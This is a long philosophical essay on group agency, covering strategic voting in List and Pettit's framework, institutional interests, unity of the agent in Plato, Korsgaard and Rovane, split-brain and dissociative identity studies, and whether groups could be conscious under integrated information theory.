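List and Pettit think a group that handles these problems well is an agent in its own right. Since it sometimes has to adopt views that most members reject, nobody can work out its view on a question just by asking the members for theirs. The philosopher Lars Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, replies that List and Pettit give too little weight to the members' tactics. Ben and Cara, for example, know how the board reaches its decisions and can vote accordingly.

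Under the premise-based rule, honest voting would fund the project, which Ben and Cara both oppose. But Ben can stop it by pretending to think it is unaffordable, and Cara can stop it by pretending to think it is useless. If both do so, the board records that the project is neither affordable nor useful, even though a majority privately disagrees with each finding.

In Moen's main example, all members of a political party believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, but most oppose policies to cut emissions. To keep the party from adopting such policies, they vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies a fact that all its members accept. This tactic is unnecessary, because the party would also vote on whether warming calls for such policies, and an honest majority would say no. Moen replies that members may not know how the others will vote and may want extra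 protection. The board is a better example for the objection, because a dishonest vote there changes the result.

Moen thinks the party fails Dennett's predictive test for agency. An observer who treats it as a rational believer would expect it to accept obvious facts, and only the members' tactics explain why it does not. Moen accepts that people hold false beliefs too, but he thinks that the parts of a person, unlike the members of a group, are not agents who mislead the whole to get their way.

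List and Pettit discuss strategic voting in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which identifies two conditions under which members gain nothing by lying. The group must judge each proposition independently, and extra support for a proposition must never turn a yes into a no. The premise-based rule fails the first condition when the group judges the project as a whole. List and Pettit therefore suggest encouraging members to care more about getting the reasons right than about the outcome, perhaps by esteeming people who judge honestly. If Ben and Cara cared mainly about the premises, they would have no reason to lie under the premise-based rule. Moen objects that a theory of real groups should not depend on people behaving so well.

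Moen (2023) takes the argument further in *Groups as fictional agents*. If Ben and Cara both care most about the outcome, the board rejects the project whether it uses the premise-based or the conclusion-based rule. If each cares most about the premise they accept, the board approves the project under either rule. Moen concludes that the members' preferences, rather than the rule, determine what the group decides.

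That conclusion fails when the members care about different things. Suppose Ben most wants to stop the project, while Cara most wants the board to recognise that it is useful. Under the premise-based rule, Ben says that the project is unaffordable, and the board rejects it. Under the conclusion-based rule, Cara votes for the project because approving it commits the board to calling it useful, and it passes with her vote and Ann's. The same people with the same motives reach opposite decisions under different rules. Moen can still explain both decisions by what individuals do, treating the rule as part of their surroundings, but the explanation has to include the rule.

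### Is a group agent a fiction?

In 2014, before Moen raised these objections, Pettit rejected three ways of treating group agents as fictions. In the first, talk of what a group believes is shorthand for what its members believe. In the second, such talk refers to whoever speaks for the group. In the third, it is a convenient device, as when scholars of international relations model countries as players in a game.

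The discursive dilemma is a good answer to the first objection. If the majority's views are inconsistent and the group's are not, the group's views cannot simply be the majority's. Moen accepts this. Pettit responds to the third objection by appealing to Dennett's test, which he thinks such groups pass.

Pettit also argues, in his essay *How to tell if a group is an agent*, that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments. His 2023 paper explains how they can do this. People who report their own intentions can later say that they misread their own minds, but a group can't, because its authorised voice creates the group's intentions rather than reporting existing ones. A firm that announces an intention can go further and promise not to change its mind.

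This does not fully answer Moen. A promise would bind the board even if Ben had lied to get the board to make it, but the promise would not explain why the board made it. Pettit grants, in a footnote to the 2023 paper that cites Moen, that "the members of the group remain ultimately in charge". So Pettit and Moen agree that people control groups, but disagree about whether a group controlled in this way can be an agent.

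Whether it is useful to treat a group as an agent depends on what one wants to predict. Someone predicting how the board will vote needs to know what Ben and Cara care about. A supplier who already has a contract with the firm mainly needs to know what the firm has agreed to do and whether it usually fulfils its contracts, since the directors who signed may have left. Treating the firm as an agent is useful for the supplier even if it is a poor way to predict the vote. Researchers can use simulations to test how much difference a voting rule makes.

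The party that denies global warming is also less puzzling from outside than Moen suggests. People often deny facts that would oblige them to do something they dislike, and an observer who knows that a party opposes emissions cuts could predict that it would play down the evidence. Moen compares the party with a woman who ignores the same evidence because she wants to keep consuming as before. He thinks the cases differ because she has no smaller agents inside her misreporting their beliefs. But Dennett's test is supposed to ignore inner workings, so this difference should not matter if the behaviour is equally predictable.

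Moen's strongest remaining argument is parsimony. He sees no reason to attribute a mind to a group if facts about individuals can explain everything the group does. This argument is stronger against Pettit than against List, who treats predictive success only as evidence of agency. A board could meet List's three conditions even if facts about Ann, Ben and Cara explained each of its decisions.

### Looking inside the group

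In *Explaining collective agency*, Fabian Corver (2025) accepts that we can interpret groups by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them, but denies that we can do this from outside. Corver holds that the main evidence should be what the members involved in the group's internal processes believe, want and intend. Others have treated a group as a black box, whose inner workings an interpreter can ignore just as we ignore one another's brain processes. Pettit instead stresses how a group deals with others.

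On Corver's approach, the secret tactics inside a party in Moen's examples are evidence of what the party believes and wants, rather than a reason to deny that it has beliefs or desires. If everyone who decides the party's policy accepts that emissions cause warming, and the party moves its offices away from a rising sea, its official denial that they do looks more like a lie than a false belief.

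But members' opinions about the question itself cannot be the only evidence. All the employees in List and Pettit's example oppose the pay sacrifice, yet a premise-based rule commits the group to it. An interpreter would also have to know that the employees intend to follow the rule, so looking inside the group means finding out what people accept on its behalf as well as what they want for themselves.

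### Interests that no member has

Armin Schulz (2026), in *Institutional conflicts of interest*, doubts that we can derive an institution's interests from its members' wishes. People disagree about how to combine the wishes, and Arrow's theorem rules out many ways to do so. Some institutions also lack members in the right sense. Democracy, for example, extends to people not yet born, who have no wishes to count. And if all the citizens of a democracy decided that they no longer wanted to govern themselves, they would be in conflict with the institution even though no two citizens disagreed.

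Schulz instead defines an institution's interests as keeping the features that make it more likely to survive or reproduce in its present environment, and losing those that make this less likely. The definition depends on a feature's current effect, whatever its history. If a fire service were so successful that there were no fires left to put out, its function would then be to prevent them.

Schulz's main example is a company whose only employee is also its owner. The company will last longer if it makes durable products, because satisfied customers come back. But the owner will have left by then and would rather make cheap products that break. Schulz sees a conflict between the company's interests and the owner's, even though only one person is involved.

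Schulz compares this with a standard game between a worker and a manager. The worker prefers to shirk unless the manager inspects, and the manager prefers not to inspect unless the worker shirks. If either always did the same thing, the other could take advantage. In his version, the worker therefore works half the time and the manager inspects half the time. The game between owner and company has the same structure, with quality control in place of inspection.

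For Schulz, a company chooses its quality controls in the sense that companies with unsuitable controls are less likely to survive, not in the sense that a manager chooses whether to inspect. He compares this with penstemon flowers, which "choose" red or orange petals where hummingbirds pollinate them because natural selection favours those colours.

He gives four signs that a collective has interests of its own:

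- It operates on a different timescale from its members.
- It includes people who do not yet exist.
- Its members divide the work into specialised roles.
- It runs on routines that people inherit from their predecessors.

On this view, the employees in a firm can come into conflict with each other or with the firm, and so can its teams. A team might grow by taking over work that the firm would do better to spread around. Teams can conflict with each other when each uses shared resources and leaves the others to maintain them. Schulz thinks firms can reduce these conflicts by linking rewards to the firm's long-term success, for example by basing pay partly on how well products last.

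This account explains how an institution can be worse off even when everyone in it gets what they want, but it does not show that the institution wants anything. Schulz uses "interest" much as biologists do when they say that selection favours egg-eating bees, and nothing in the company has to represent the company's survival as an aim. He acknowledges that one could often describe the same cases as individuals following inherited rules with unintended results, but he thinks his description is better because it shows what these conflicts have in common with ordinary ones. That is a good reason to use the same mathematics for both kinds of conflict, but not to conclude that the institution has aims, since the mathematics would work equally well for flowers.

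An institution's interest in surviving can also conflict with its founding aim. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine brought the disease under control in the 1950s, the charity could have closed, but in 1958 it took up the prevention of birth defects. The change served the charity's interest, in Schulz's sense, but it also suited staff and volunteers who wanted to carry on. It is therefore hard to tell whether the institution's interest explains anything that theirs does not.

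## The split-personality objection

List and Pettit's procedures can give a group consistent views, but they don't stop its members from working against each other afterwards. They also require members to reason for the group as well as for themselves. For both reasons, someone might object that a group agent has something like a split personality. The phrase isn't a standard name in philosophy, and it covers three different objections. Suppose a village council owns a playing field.

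- **A divided group.** Half the councillors want to sell the field for housing and half want to keep it. Each half uses the committees it controls to undo the other's work, so the council looks like two agents sharing an office.
- **A divided member.** One councillor privately wants the houses. In meetings, though, she works out what the council should do given everything its members have said, and concludes that it should keep the field. She seems to think as two agents.
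- **Shared members.** The councillors are also the entire committee of the football club. As the council they resolve to sell the field, and as the club they resolve to go on playing there. Two group agents with incompatible aims have exactly the same members.

### Plato and Korsgaard on acting as one

The complaint about divided groups goes back to Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus claims that injustice makes people strong. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates concludes that thieves who carry out a robbery must have some justice among themselves, however badly they treat their victims. He then applies the argument to a single person, saying that an unjust man can accomplish nothing "because of inner faction and lack of self-agreement" (Paul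 Shorey's 1930 translation).

The argument shows that thieves need some way to avoid fighting each other, but not that they need justice. John Locke thought outlaws keep rules among themselves merely for convenience, and a boss who frightens the whole gang might keep the peace just as well.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that other states are really "many cities". Even a small one contains a city of the rich and a city of the poor, which are at war with each other and divided themselves. He concludes that an enemy who deals with such a city as one will be making a mistake, but an enemy who offers one faction the property and power of the other will always have plenty of allies. His reasoning is close to Dennett's test because it counts agents by which way of treating them works.

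Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, argues that for Plato every human soul has "an unearned unity", while only a few also have the unity that virtue earns. So for Plato, someone torn by conflicting desires is still one person, even though a city divided between rich and poor is not one city.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made the thieves central to an account of action. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), she admits that the argument seems to contradict experience, since unjust people accomplish things all the time. She replies that an action, unlike a blush, has to come from the person as a whole. In the account she finds in Plato, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit, the part of the soul that feels anger and indignation, carries out the decision. A city goes through the same steps when its people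 ask for a road, its rulers approve it and its officials build it. A constitution settles who takes each step, and so lets the citizens act as one agent. If a president starts a war without the consent of congress that the constitution requires, he usurps part of that procedure, and by Korsgaard's standard the war is less fully the state's own act.

Korsgaard had given a simpler argument ten years earlier in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She asks the reader to imagine that the two halves of their brain disagree and each send their own orders to the limbs. Until the halves agree, neither gets anything done. A person is one agent at any moment because they have to act and have only one body to act with. Careers and friendships extend this unity over time, since nobody can pursue them in a single moment. Groups that need to act have to unify themselves too, and she says there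 are "agents of different sizes in the world". A nation is a people with a shared history. It becomes a state by adopting ways to resolve conflicts and make decisions.

The argument from having one body is weaker for groups, because two ministries can carry out opposed policies for years, whereas nobody can raise and lower the same arm at once. Korsgaard can still say that such a government is failing at something it is trying to do. Garnett, discussing her later book *Self-Constitution*, explains that on her view anyone who tries to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason. A council split into factions could then be a single agent, though a poorly unified one.

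### Rovane on agents of different sizes

Carol Rovane agrees with Korsgaard that an agent has to unify itself, but denies that it has to match a human body. Rovane (2017) holds in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* that an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that fall under a single commitment to rational unity. An agent with this commitment tries to remove contradictions from its beliefs, accept what follows from them and rank its options without cycles. It then tries to judge what would be best given everything it thinks. It will often fail, but it shows its commitment by criticising itself when it does. People do not normally criticise themselves for holding beliefs that contradict a stranger's.

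Nothing in biology determines how much of a life, or how many lives, the commitment covers. A baby acts on impulse. Children begin to coordinate their thoughts when they take up projects that impulses could ruin, such as building something or saving for something. These projects need unity only for a while, but a career may need it across most of a life, and some projects need it across many people. Rovane distinguishes an agent's deliberative point of view from two others that come with normal development: a stream of conscious experience, and a body from which to perceive and move. She thinks group agents seem so strange because we tend to assume that the three always coincide.

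Rovane's main example is her own department at Columbia University, which had to redesign its doctoral requirements. In *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014), she reports that her colleagues disagreed about languages, logic, history and examinations, while she wanted no general requirement except a dissertation. If the department had voted on each item and students had then asked why they had to learn German, the director of graduate studies could have answered only that a majority had voted for it, for various reasons.

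The department instead pooled everyone's considerations and tried to work out what they implied together. Foreign languages give access to more research, but a language certificate is of little use unless the standard is high. A high standard takes time away from philosophy, and the higher it is, the fewer languages a department can demand. If the department decided that an easy language requirement was pointless, it also had to ask whether an easy logic requirement was too. This reasoning took place in the professors' heads and conversations, but Rovane attributes it to the department. She says the part that her own brain and body carried out was "literally not mine".

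The members are therefore divided. The department reasons only from thoughts that bear on its purposes, and Rovane's private projects draw on the rest of her thoughts. The part of her outside the department is then an agent "somewhat smaller than human size". In her view, when a group becomes more unified, its members' lives typically become less unified.

Rovane does not offer this as an objection to group agents. She sees nothing irrational in the split, because each thought still falls under some commitment to unity, even though no single commitment covers the whole human being. She allows one exception, based on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of a general will. If a political community exists only to protect each citizen's life and liberty, citizens can adopt its aims as means to their own, and no part of them has to split off. She thinks orchestras and teams of scientists are different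 because they can pursue music or knowledge for its own sake.

If an agent is the product of effort, the puzzle is whose effort. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a version of this puzzle against Pettit. A collection of people is supposed to become an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how the collection could undertake anything before it was an agent. Rovane replies to the general puzzle that no earlier agent is needed. Human beings can deliberate, and a point of view forms as they begin to weigh considerations together. That is plausible for a department, but its professors could already reason before they met, so the example doesn't show that a group could unify itself without members who are already fairly unified.

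### Do the members stay whole?

List and Pettit hold that human beings are natural persons who remain agents in their own right, whatever groups they join. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had suggested that people have multiple identities, and List and Pettit replied that it was "little short of comic" to imagine each person as an arena in which these identities have their own voices. On their view, a professor who reasons on behalf of her department is still a single person, doing part of her job.

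Rovane objects that if the department is an agent in its own right, with its own point of view, its thoughts should not also be the thoughts of many separate people. Yet people seem to reason on behalf of others without their personalities splitting. A barrister can work out the best defence for a client she privately thinks guilty, and she knows throughout why she is doing it. Rovane distinguishes merely imagining another point of view from deliberating, which leads to choice and action. But the barrister's reasoning also leads to action, because she presents the defence in court.

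Rovane's explanation of why she cooperates also suggests that she remains whole. She believes it is better for the department to exist than not, and better for its members to reason together than to vote or obey a dictator. She can reach these conclusions only from a point of view that includes both the department and her own preferences.

Her other example, the Manhattan Project, raises the same difficulty. General Leslie Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for secrecy. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they pool their findings and told them not to come to meetings with their minds made up. Rovane regards the result as a single group deliberation. But some of the scientists developed doubts about building a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944. In doing so he weighed the project's aim against his conscience, which an agent confined to one side of the division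 could not have done. Rovane objects that when people withdraw to avoid personal guilt, the group often continues to act badly. That is a good reason to hold groups responsible as well as their members, but it does not show that the members are divided.

A professor would be divided in Rovane's sense if she saw no more need to reconcile the reasoning she does for her department with her private reasoning than to reconcile her views with a colleague's. Some people may live like that, but most people whose job conflicts with their conscience seem to think the conflict is a problem for them, and not just for their employer.

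### The same people in two groups

No one clearly defends the complaint about shared members. Rovane's nearest example is a pupil who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She suggests that the pupil may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school. But the family and the school have different members, so the example is about a divided person.

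In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano discussed a case in which the justices of the US Supreme Court also make up a committee on judicial ethics. He was interested in what groups are, not in conflicting aims, but his case suggests how to answer the objection. The court and the committee have the same members but are different groups, since each could gain or lose members without the other doing so. Likewise, the council and the football club have separate rules, records and powers. Each can have consistent aims even though its aims conflict with the other's, just as two firms with different employees can.

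Here, though, the same people have to carry out both plans. When a buyer offers a good price for the field, the shared members must decide which group to let down. They will probably decide as individuals, unless one group has authority over the other. Sharing members therefore makes conflict between the groups awkward, but it doesn't make either group incoherent.

### Weakness of will

Conflict inside one human being is so common that it can't be enough to make two agents. Philosophers use the Greek word akrasia for acting against one's own judgement of what is best. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that such actions are often, but not always, irrational or blameworthy. Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, uses Plato's comparison of the city and the soul to explain akrasia. *Weakness of Political Will* (2024) argues that governments can suffer from it,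 and that people who complain that a government lacks the "political will" to act are accusing it of a kind of akrasia. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, notes that philosophers have discussed this failing much less in companies than in people.

People sometimes deliberately restrict what they can do later to guard against their own weakness, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. In an experiment in the Philippines, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin arranged for a bank to offer 710 customers a savings account that locked their money away until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 customers opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group.

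People who break their own resolutions usually regard this as a lapse and criticise themselves for it. By Rovane's standard, that makes each of them a single agent who has fallen short. This is a reason not to describe the saver as two agents, one of whom locks up the other's money. By the same standard, a council that breaks its own budget is still one agent if it treats the overspending as a mistake.

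### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues devised ways to test each half separately. A patient stares at a dot while a word appears to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. A word on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, which in most people cannot speak. The patient says they saw nothing, but their left hand, which the right half mainly controls, can find the named object by touch.

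This shows that the halves can have different information, but not that they have different goals. A 1977 report by Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga comes closer. Their patient, a teenager known as P.S., was unusual because the right half of his brain could spell. When they asked him aloud what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman. When they showed the key word of the question only to the right half, his left hand arranged letters to spell "automobile race". The halves may have had different ambitions, but many teenagers with undivided brains would also give different answers if asked twice.

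In another test, the left half of P.S.'s brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The researchers asked why, and he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that spoke had not seen the snow, so it invented a reason. But it treated the left hand's choice as P.S.'s own and tried to make sense of it, which is not how people usually respond to a stranger's choices.

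More recent work disputes how deep the division goes. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, whether a shape had appeared anywhere in view and where it was, but could not compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others replied that each half of the brain has some control over both sides of the body, and that the halves can cue each other through small movements. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person, partly because neither mind thinks of the other as somebody else.

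Korsgaard and Rovane draw different lessons from these patients. For a time after the operation, some patients find one hand unbuttoning a shirt while the other buttons it, but most soon act normally in daily life. Korsgaard notes that if one half of the brain turns the neck to look at something, the other half feels the tug and looks too. She takes this as a sign that sharing a body forces the halves to work together. Rovane replies that this kind of coordination is automatic and occurs in other animals too, so it isn't a commitment to rational unity. The experiments support Korsgaard's claim that a shared body encourages cooperation, but they don't show how many agents there are, because two agents that communicate well could behave just like one.

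### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to switch between identities that may have different names, memories and wishes. One identity often reports no memory of what another did. If this amnesia were complete, one identity could hardly take another's plans into account.

In 2003, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested the amnesia in 31 patients, who each learned material in one identity and took memory tests in another. The team compared them with 50 people without the disorder, half of whom pretended to have amnesia. Twenty-one patients said they remembered nothing of the learning session, yet the patients' recall and recognition scores were no different from those of the people who were not pretending. The material was emotionally neutral, so the result might not have applied to personal memories.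 In 2012, Huntjens and two colleagues therefore tested 11 patients with details from their own lives, and again found that information passed between identities that reported amnesia.

Other evidence suggests that the identities are not simply an act. Also in 2012, Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 patients while they listened, in each of two identities, to accounts of a traumatic memory and a neutral one. Eighteen healthy people tried to simulate the switch between identities. The patients' brain blood flow and bodily reactions differed between identities in ways that the simulators did not reproduce. Sceptics, including the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld, have argued that therapists' suggestions and ideas from popular culture help to create the identities. They can also point out that the simulators had far less practice.

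The two sets of results are compatible, since a person could have very different emotional states that all draw on the same memories. Neither set shows how many agents there are, because two people can know the same list of words, and one person's heart can race in one mood and not in another. To apply Rovane's test, researchers would have to find out whether one identity feels bound by a promise that another made, or tries to resolve contradictions between their plans. The memory tests and brain scans did not examine this.

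### One fuel, two ministries

Suppose diesel costs €1.50 a litre. The environment ministry taxes it at 20 cents a litre to cut emissions, while the transport ministry pays every buyer 20 cents a litre to help people who depend on lorries and tractors. Buyers still pay €1.50 overall, so neither ministry achieves anything. If they buy a billion litres a year, the government collects and returns €200 million, and pays two sets of officials to do it. The ministries resemble Korsgaard's two halves of a brain, except that they can go on working against each other indefinitely.

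The payments alone do not show whether the government is one inconsistent agent or two agents. The government might also be one consistent agent with a more complicated aim, if the subsidy went only to farmers and the cabinet wanted to discourage driving without raising the price of food. A useful test is to ask what would happen if the environment ministry raised its tax by another 5 cents.

| If the government is | We should expect |
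|---|---|
| One consistent agent | Both ministries give the same explanation of who should pay more, and the subsidy changes only if that explanation requires it |
| One inconsistent agent | Somebody with authority over both ministries treats the clash as a mistake, and both accept the correction |
| Two agents | The transport ministry adds 5 cents to its subsidy to cancel the tax, conceals its plans or bargains with the other ministry |

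Germany offers a similar, real case. It taxes diesel at about 47 cents a litre and refunds about 21 cents of this to farmers. The same customs service collects the tax and pays the refund, so opposed payments don't require opposed agents. In December 2023 the leaders of the governing coalition agreed to abolish the refund to help close a budget gap. The agriculture minister, Cem Özdemir, objected in public, and farmers drove their tractors into Berlin. The government then decided to phase the refund out over several years, and Özdemir's ministry did not set up a rival payment to replace it. This looks like one agent arguing with itself and reaching a decision. The unity did not last long, since a later coalition restored the full refund from 2026, but individual people also change their minds.

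Open disagreement between ministers is therefore poor evidence of two agents. Records of what officials did once they knew about the clash would be better evidence. In the invented case, the ministries might have set up their schemes years apart without noticing that the schemes cancelled each other out. If an auditor pointed this out and the cabinet dropped one scheme, the government would have behaved like a person who finds two clashing appointments in a diary and cancels one. If each ministry instead asked for a bigger budget to defeat the other, a fuel company would be better off following Socrates' advice and negotiating with them separately.

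## What unity a group mind would need

A government whose ministries worked together perfectly might still feel nothing. Philosophers call the felt side of mental life, such as the look of red or the pain of a burn, phenomenal consciousness. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) distinguishes it from awareness, which means having information available for reasoning and action. In this sense, List's university is more or less asleep during vacations, when it responds only to emergencies. The FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, but it may not feel like anything to be the FBI.

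### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) makes the most elaborate case for group experience in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious too, so a conscious being need not be clever.

Schwitzgebel then imagines two intelligent alien species. One is a squid-like animal whose brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which it can detach and control remotely with light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth and appreciates Shakespeare, but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny these aliens experience just because their parts are separate or are themselves animals. The United States also has separate parts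 that are animals, and he thinks it is at least as intelligent as a rabbit.

He first supports this by estimating how much information Americans exchange. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, an eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans look at is the work of other people. If 1/300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as communication, the total is also about 10<sup>14</sup>. The estimate is loose because it could count looking at a building as communication from its builders.

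Schwitzgebel accepts that the quantity of information is not enough, because an enormous download would not be conscious. The information must also serve coordinated, goal-directed responses, so his argument depends heavily on how the United States behaves. It expanded west and retaliated after al-Qaeda attacked New York. It watches for asteroids, and its army goes around mountains. None of this requires Americans to share aims. Many opposed the invasion of Iraq, but the army still reached Baghdad.

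Schwitzgebel is not sure that the country is conscious. His argument may instead challenge materialists to find a good criterion for consciousness that excludes it, or give everyone a reason to distrust grand theories of mind. According to his blog post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), about half of the materialist philosophers who answered his emails did not rule out that the country is conscious.

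### Chalmers, Dretske and Kammerer

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities may come mostly from its clever citizens and only slightly from how they interact. Two people steering a mechanical mammoth from inside would not give it a mind. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that animals also rely on specialised subsystems for much of what they do, as when a rabbit's visual system detects a snake and passes on the result. But a citizen, unlike a visual system, can think and plan without the rest of the country.

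Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, much as a column of mercury indicates temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that the citizens are parts of the country, not outside users.

François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a more precise rule. Suppose a group is organised in a way that would normally be enough for some conscious state. Kammerer denies that the group has that state if two conditions hold:

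- At least one member has a role that requires consciously representing the group, such as what it is or what it should do.
- The group would lose the organisation needed for that state if no member had such a role.

Under this rule, the insect-filled mammoth can still be conscious because its insects know nothing about the mammoth, but the United States can't be, because it wouldn't function as it does if nobody in it had any idea of the country. Kammerer defends the rule by appealing to simplicity, just as we don't attribute feelings to a puppet when the puppeteer's mind explains its movements.

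Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers with the case of Leo, who processes video from a deep-sea trench for a group that consciously sees through it. Leo starts the job before he has heard of the group and works the same way after he learns of it. One day he is depressed and keeps working only because he feels he owes it to the group. By Kammerer's rule, the group apparently stops seeing the trench that day, although the video and the group's behaviour are unchanged. Kammerer could say that the job does not strictly require Leo to think of the group, but Schwitzgebel suspects that hardly any role strictly requires this. He adds that explanations at the level of the group are often simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at a site because it offered the clearest path to the capital is far simpler than listing every soldier's motives.

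Under Kammerer's rule, if a group holds together because its members consciously work for what they think it should do, that counts against its having a mind. The rule would therefore exclude most of Pettit's group agents, whose members knowingly go along with the group, but it would not exclude a honeybee colony.

### Integrated information

Christian List doubts that group agents feel anything. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is more conscious the higher its phi, a measure of the information that the whole generates beyond what its parts generate separately. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) gives the example of a digital camera with a million light sensors. The sensors can be in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different combinations of states, but phi is zero because each sensor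 responds only to its own patch of the scene.

There are several versions of phi. List uses a simple one from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide the system into two sides, A and B. Fix the state of A, set B at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state becomes. Call this EI(B→A). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

Φ = EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

Phi is this total for the division whose two sides depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes. Suppose Dina and Emil each hold a flag up or down and can change its position every minute.

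| What they do each minute | Phi |
|---|---|
| Each reverses their own flag | 0 bits |
| Each copies the other's last position | 2 bits |
| Dina copies Emil's last position, and Emil does the opposite of hers | 2 bits |

In the last case, Dina could be trying to make the flags match and Emil trying to make them differ. Their goals are opposed, but phi is as high as when they copy each other, because it measures how much the parts affect each other, whether or not they agree. If they wanted the same thing but ignored each other, phi would be zero.

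Some evidence from brains supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently produces no experience, and researchers think its phi is lower. When they stimulate the cortex of a conscious person with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and varied. When consciousness fades, the response becomes local or uniform. However, Aaronson has described a possible number-crunching system with very high phi and nothing like intelligence. List therefore needs only the weaker claim that high phi is necessary for much consciousness. He gives three reasons to expect low phi in groups:

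- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, so a division between units cuts few strong connections.
- A board of directors would keep much of its order if a random process replaced some of its members.
- Most of the information processing happens inside individuals, and the connections between them add only moderately to it.

List concludes that a group agent's phi would not be remotely close to that of a mouse's brain, though this is an informed guess because he doesn't calculate phi for any group. Tononi's theory also has an exclusion postulate, which says that only the level with the highest phi is conscious. Groups would then not be conscious, because their members would have higher phi. Schwitzgebel objects that if a large enough election integrated more information than a brain, a single postal vote could make every voter lose consciousness.

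Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that List's reasons apply only to some groups. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember things. Kramer thinks only information relevant to the group's task matters, which would tie a group's experience closely to its goal. A platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch, and a company would feel nothing outside working hours.

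But phi, as List defines it, covers every change in a system, whether or not it matters to a task. Two tennis players also exchange far less information than the two halves of either player's brain do. Kramer's examples show that some groups are more integrated than List suggests, but not that any is as integrated as a rabbit's brain.

Even a highly integrated group would have to combine several points of view into one. If one soldier hears a bang and another hears silence, it is unclear what the platoon would hear. Kramer suggests it would hear the bang, because it needs to respond to it. But there may not always be a definite number of minds. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a possible mind, based on a science-fiction novel, that is neither clearly one subject nor clearly many.

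### Estimating phi in real groups

Researchers can calculate phi exactly only if they know all the rules by which a system changes, and they rarely do. Engel and Malone instead estimated it from records of who was active when. In their first study, 68 groups of four did tasks on laptops, such as thinking of uses for a brick and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups sat together and talked, while others could only send text messages. For the groups that talked, software recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second, and Engel and Malone measured how speech at one moment depended on speech two seconds earlier.

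Groups with higher phi did better on the tasks overall, with a correlation of 0.37. That means phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in performance. Without one unusually low-scoring group, the correlation fell to 0.29 but was still statistically significant.

Their second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles. Groups of editors who worked on higher-quality articles had higher phi, even after adjustment for the number of editors and edits. The third study used one-minute samples of internet backbone traffic. Phi rose over six years in samples with a fixed number of machines.

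These figures don't show that any group feels anything, and Engel and Malone don't claim they do. When four people are recorded only as speaking or silent, phi cannot exceed four bits, whatever they are thinking or feeling, so it cannot be compared with a brain's phi. Engel and Malone also say that simpler measures might predict performance equally well.

The studies did not test whether shared aims raise phi. The Wikipedia records showed who edited an article but not what they changed, so someone who deleted another editor's work looked the same as someone who improved it. *Team flow is a unique brain state associated with enhanced information integration* comes closer to testing this. It reports greater integration when people are absorbed together in a common goal, in this case playing a musical rhythm game. But the comparison conditions disrupted the music or hid the partner, so the shared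 goal may not have caused the difference.

### What theories of consciousness require

Other theories set different conditions. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace collects it from specialised parts and sends it to all the rest. A cabinet meeting shares information between ministries in a similar way, and rival ministers can compete to be heard there. List accepts that a group could have such a workspace, but doubts that this would explain why anything is felt. According to higher-order theories, a system is conscious if it represents its own mental states, as a board might do when it records its beliefs in its minutes.

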